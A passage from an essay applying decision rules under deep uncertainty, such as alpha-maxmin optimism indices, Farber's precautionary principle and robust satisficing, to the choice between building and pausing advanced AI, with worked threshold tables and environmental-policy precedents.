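Pettigrew does not claim to have proved that anyone should hasten extinction, and he notes that many people will take the conclusion as a reason to reject the approach behind it. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh answer that even a very cautious person has better ways to prevent a miserable future, such as working against permanent totalitarianism. They add that bringing about extinction would probably require force, which could make a miserable future more likely. These are good reasons not to pursue extinction in practice, but the difficulty remains that a low index favours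 extinction whenever the alternative includes a small possibility of something much worse.

### Environmental policy as a precedent

Environmental economists have had to choose policies for everyone under similar uncertainty. Woodward and Bishop (1997), in *How to Decide When Experts Disagree*, argue that a panel of experts who disagree widely can leave a policymaker close to complete ignorance. Arrow and Hurwicz's theorem then implies that she should consider the extremes of the experts' views instead of the midpoint. They applied this idea to global warming, using William Nordhaus's DICE model of the climate and the economy.

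This is a reason to take the most alarming and the most reassuring experts seriously, but the theorem does not determine how much weight each should get. A policymaker who treats disagreement as ignorance also discards information, such as how many experts hold each view and how good their track records are.

Athanassoglou and Bosetti (2015), in *Setting Environmental Policy When Experts Disagree*, used a variant of alpha-maxmin to evaluate research on renewable energy, and let the experts' probabilities depend on the policy. A decision about AI also requires probabilities that depend on the policy, because building and pausing carry different risks.

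*Precautionary principle as a rule of choice with optimism on windfall gains* (Basili, Chateauneuf and Fontini, 2008) assumes that a decision maker is pessimistic about unfamiliar, catastrophic losses, optimistic about unfamiliar windfall gains, and neutral about familiar outcomes. The resulting rule resembles Ellsberg's, which combines a best estimate with the best and worst cases. Advanced AI could bring both a catastrophe and a windfall, so the decision maker would still have to decide how to weigh her pessimism about one against her optimism about the other. Aldred's view that no gain can outweigh some losses would settle this, but the Hurwicz rule cannot accommodate that view.

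In Farber (2012), in *Uncertainty*, the legal scholar Daniel Farber turns alpha-maxmin into an "α-precautionary principle" for regulators. He puts α on the worst case, so the values here are 1 minus his. In his example, climate change could at worst cost $1,000 trillion and at best bring a benefit of $1 trillion. Even with an index of 0.99, doing nothing has a cost of about $9 trillion:

0.01 × 1,000 − 0.99 × 1 = 9.01.

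Farber takes his worst case from an estimate of $10^16 but converts it incorrectly. The estimate equals $10,000 trillion, which raises the cost to about $99 trillion and strengthens his case. Even with his original figures, doing nothing has a positive cost at every index below 0.999, so people with very different attitudes can agree that some action is worth paying for.

He is less definite about nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of billionths of a metre. Because it could bring extraordinary benefits as well as serious harm, he would let research continue but restrict uses that expose the public until more is known about the risks. Advanced AI is more like nanotechnology than like climate change in that its potential benefits are also enormous, so the choice of index can matter much more than it does for climate change.

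### Inferring an index from past decisions

Farber suggests that officials could develop norms for the index through experience. Governments have already decided whether to allow nuclear power, genetic engineering and research on dangerous viruses, and those decisions might seem to reflect such a norm.

Suppose nuclear power yields 100 at best and −1,000 after a disaster, while doing without it yields 50. Under the plain Hurwicz rule, a government would build reactors only if its optimism index were at least 1,050/1,100, or about 0.95, so one that builds them looks like an extreme optimist. But if its engineers are sure that the chance of a disaster is at most 1 per cent, the lowest expected utility of building is 89. Even a complete pessimist would then build, since 89 is more than 50, so we can't infer the government's index from its decision.

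An agency can also seem optimistic when it ignores a danger for another reason. Farber reports that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission refused to discuss terrorist attacks in its environmental impact statements because it could not quantify the risk. Someone who inferred an index from those statements would mistake the Commission's requirement that risks be quantified for optimism under uncertainty.

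Even an explicit weight may combine several judgements. The economist Nicholas Stern chose one for his 2006 review of climate change. According to Farber, it reflected rough judgements about which probabilities were plausible, how severe the losses would be, and how cautious a policymaker should be. Anyone who applied Stern's weight to AI would carry over his opinions about the climate.

The historical record is also biased, because a society that risked extinction and died out would not be here to report it. And if an earlier government was reckless, that doesn't justify taking another risk.

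### Letting an institution choose

A public body could set the index openly. Farber proposes that an oversight agency, such as the White House's Office of Management and Budget, publish benchmark values for the index, along with rules for testing how a decision changes as the index varies. The oversight agency could then review cases where another agency departed from the benchmark. This would at least prevent one agency from being very cautious and another very bold for no stated reason.

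The arrangement sets out how to choose the index but doesn't give its value, so its authority depends on who runs it. AI companies keep much of the profit from building, while a catastrophe would harm everyone, so they have a reason to lobby for a high index. A government that expects to win a race has a similar reason. A company that has fallen behind might favour a low index if a pause would hold back its rivals.

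Setting the index before anyone calculates the threshold for a particular decision would make it harder to choose a convenient value. But an agency could still get the result it wanted by changing the utilities, the list of possible states or the highest estimate of risk. Independent oversight would have to cover these inputs too.

Normal accountability is weaker for this choice than for most policies. Voters can dismiss a government that handles a flood badly, but they could not dismiss one after extinction. People in other countries have no vote, and could reasonably reject an index that one country's officials chose for them.

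### Publishing the threshold

A government could instead publish the threshold for each decision and the assumptions behind it, and let people debate which side of the threshold is defensible. Farber thinks alpha-maxmin suits public debate because it reduces a technical problem to three questions: what the best plausible case is, what the worst plausible case is, and how to balance them. Politicians and citizens can answer these without understanding the models.

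The proposals so far that produce a number suggest an index between about 0.17, the equivalent of Buchak's limit, and 0.5. If the threshold lies outside this range, they all lead to the same decision. If it is 0.4, people would have to defend a particular attitude, but only precisely enough to show whether the index should be above or below 0.4.

A single published figure for AI would be misleading, because the earlier calculations gave thresholds from 0.004 to 0.97 under complete ignorance, depending mostly on the utilities assigned to extinction and to the best future. A government would have to publish a table of thresholds and say which assumptions it accepted. Much of the debate would then be about those assumptions.

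One objection is that the government still has to act, and each action implies a range for its index. If it pauses at a threshold of 0.4, it acts as though its index were at most 0.4. If it also licenses research on a dangerous virus at a threshold of 0.6, it acts as though its index were at least 0.6, so no single index fits both decisions.

The objection is correct if the government accepts the rule and the published inputs. But choosing a side of a threshold requires much less than defending an exact index, and the published figures would let critics find conflicts between the government's decisions. The government could then revise one of those decisions or explain why the two cases warrant different degrees of optimism. It could also say that it decided on grounds the rule leaves out, such as the intermediate outcomes. Its decision would then imply nothing about an index.

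### Options that are acceptable in many scenarios

Another approach is to stop looking for the option with the highest score. Robust decision making, a method developed at the RAND Corporation around 2000, uses computers to simulate how each policy would perform in a very large number of possible futures. Planners then look for a policy that does reasonably well in most of them. Mogensen and Thorstad's *Tough enough?* examines the principle behind this method, robust satisficing, where "satisficing" means settling for a good enough option.

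They object that alpha-maxmin gives the most extreme probability distributions too much influence. It evaluates each option using only the two distributions that give it the highest and lowest expected utility, even when most of the others give quite different results. Robust satisficing uses all the distributions and counts how many make an option acceptable.

The earlier example with ranges shows how this works. The chance of extinction is 2 to 50 per cent if we build and 1 to 20 per cent if we pause. Extinction has a utility of 0, surviving after building 100 and surviving after a pause 70. The table shows what share of each range gives an expected utility at or above a chosen level:

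| Acceptable level | Build | Pause |
|---|---|---|
| 55 | 90% | 100% |
| 60 | 79% | 70% |
| 75 | 48% | 0% |

Pausing is more robust if the lowest acceptable expected utility is 55, and building is more robust if it is 60 or 75. The order changes at about 58.3, which is also the Hurwicz score of both options at the threshold index of 0.17. The two values match because, if we count every part of each range equally, the share of an option's range that reaches a given level equals the share of indices at which its Hurwicz score reaches that level. So in this example, someone who picks an acceptable level has in effect chosen whether their index is above or below the threshold.

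A "good enough" level may still be easier to discuss than an index, because people can ask whether a future is acceptable without first deciding how optimistic to be. But people who disagree about building will probably also disagree about how much loss they can accept.

Mogensen and Thorstad raise the further difficulty of how to count distributions. Measuring each range on a logarithmic scale changes the shares at a level of 60 from 79 and 70 per cent to 93 and 89 per cent. Any such measure looks like a set of probabilities for the probabilities, which planners hoped to avoid. Mogensen and Thorstad consider the reply that no distribution in the set need be correct, so a measure of the set does not give each one's probability of being correct, but they are not sure it succeeds.

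They also discuss an older rule, Starr's domain criterion, which has no "good enough" level. It scores each option by the share of distributions under which that option has the highest expected utility. If the two risks in the example vary independently and evenly across their ranges, building is better in about 74 per cent of combinations. But the score doesn't reflect how much worse building is in the other 26 per cent, which is a serious defect when catastrophe is possible.

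Robustness is most useful for finding measures that do not require choosing between building and pausing. *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?* gives the example of protecting whistleblowers at AI companies, which would help people learn of many of the largest risks before they materialise. It also argues that a pause would give the world time to prepare for all sorts of risks. That makes a pause look robust too, unless it lets a more dangerous developer take the lead.

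### Whether the dispute over AI is about attitude

Most public arguments about pausing are about what would happen. Irving and Amodei disagree about how dangerous building advanced AI would be, while Amodei, Hodak and Krueger each warn of a different way a pause or slowdown could go wrong. None of their arguments depends on a particular optimism index.

One can test whether attitude matters by asking what would happen if opponents exchanged indices but kept their own estimates. The figures below are illustrative and use the same utilities as before:

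| Estimates | Risk if we build | Risk if we pause | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building is very dangerous | 50% to 95% | 5% to 20% | Pause at every index |
| Careful building is fairly safe | 1% to 5% | 1% to 20% | Build at every index |
| Building could be safe or very dangerous | 2% to 50% | 1% to 20% | Build if the index is above 0.17 |

If one person accepts the estimates in the first row and another accepts those in the second, swapping estimates would change both their minds, but swapping indices would change neither. The adversarial collaboration described earlier suggests that real disputes often come from different estimates too, since its two groups still gave very different probabilities of catastrophe after discussing their differences.

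Other disagreements are about values. In 2026, wolajacy compared outcomes when he argued that never developing superintelligence would be worse than a moderate risk of extinction. Someone who thinks extinction is far worse than a permanent pause could accept all his probabilities, share his index and still want to stop development.

Attitude matters most for people whose estimates resemble the third row. Irving, who does not claim that his estimate of 50 per cent is precise, may be one of them. Someone who gives a single figure like his may have a wide range in mind, and may already have allowed for some caution. Asking people for their highest and lowest estimates under each policy, and separately how bad they think each outcome would be, would help show who disagrees about the facts and who disagrees about how much risk to accept.

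The answers would also show which new evidence could change people's minds. Reliable inspections could persuade someone who opposes a pause because a rival might cheat, whatever her index, but not someone who opposes it because a delay would lead to deaths.
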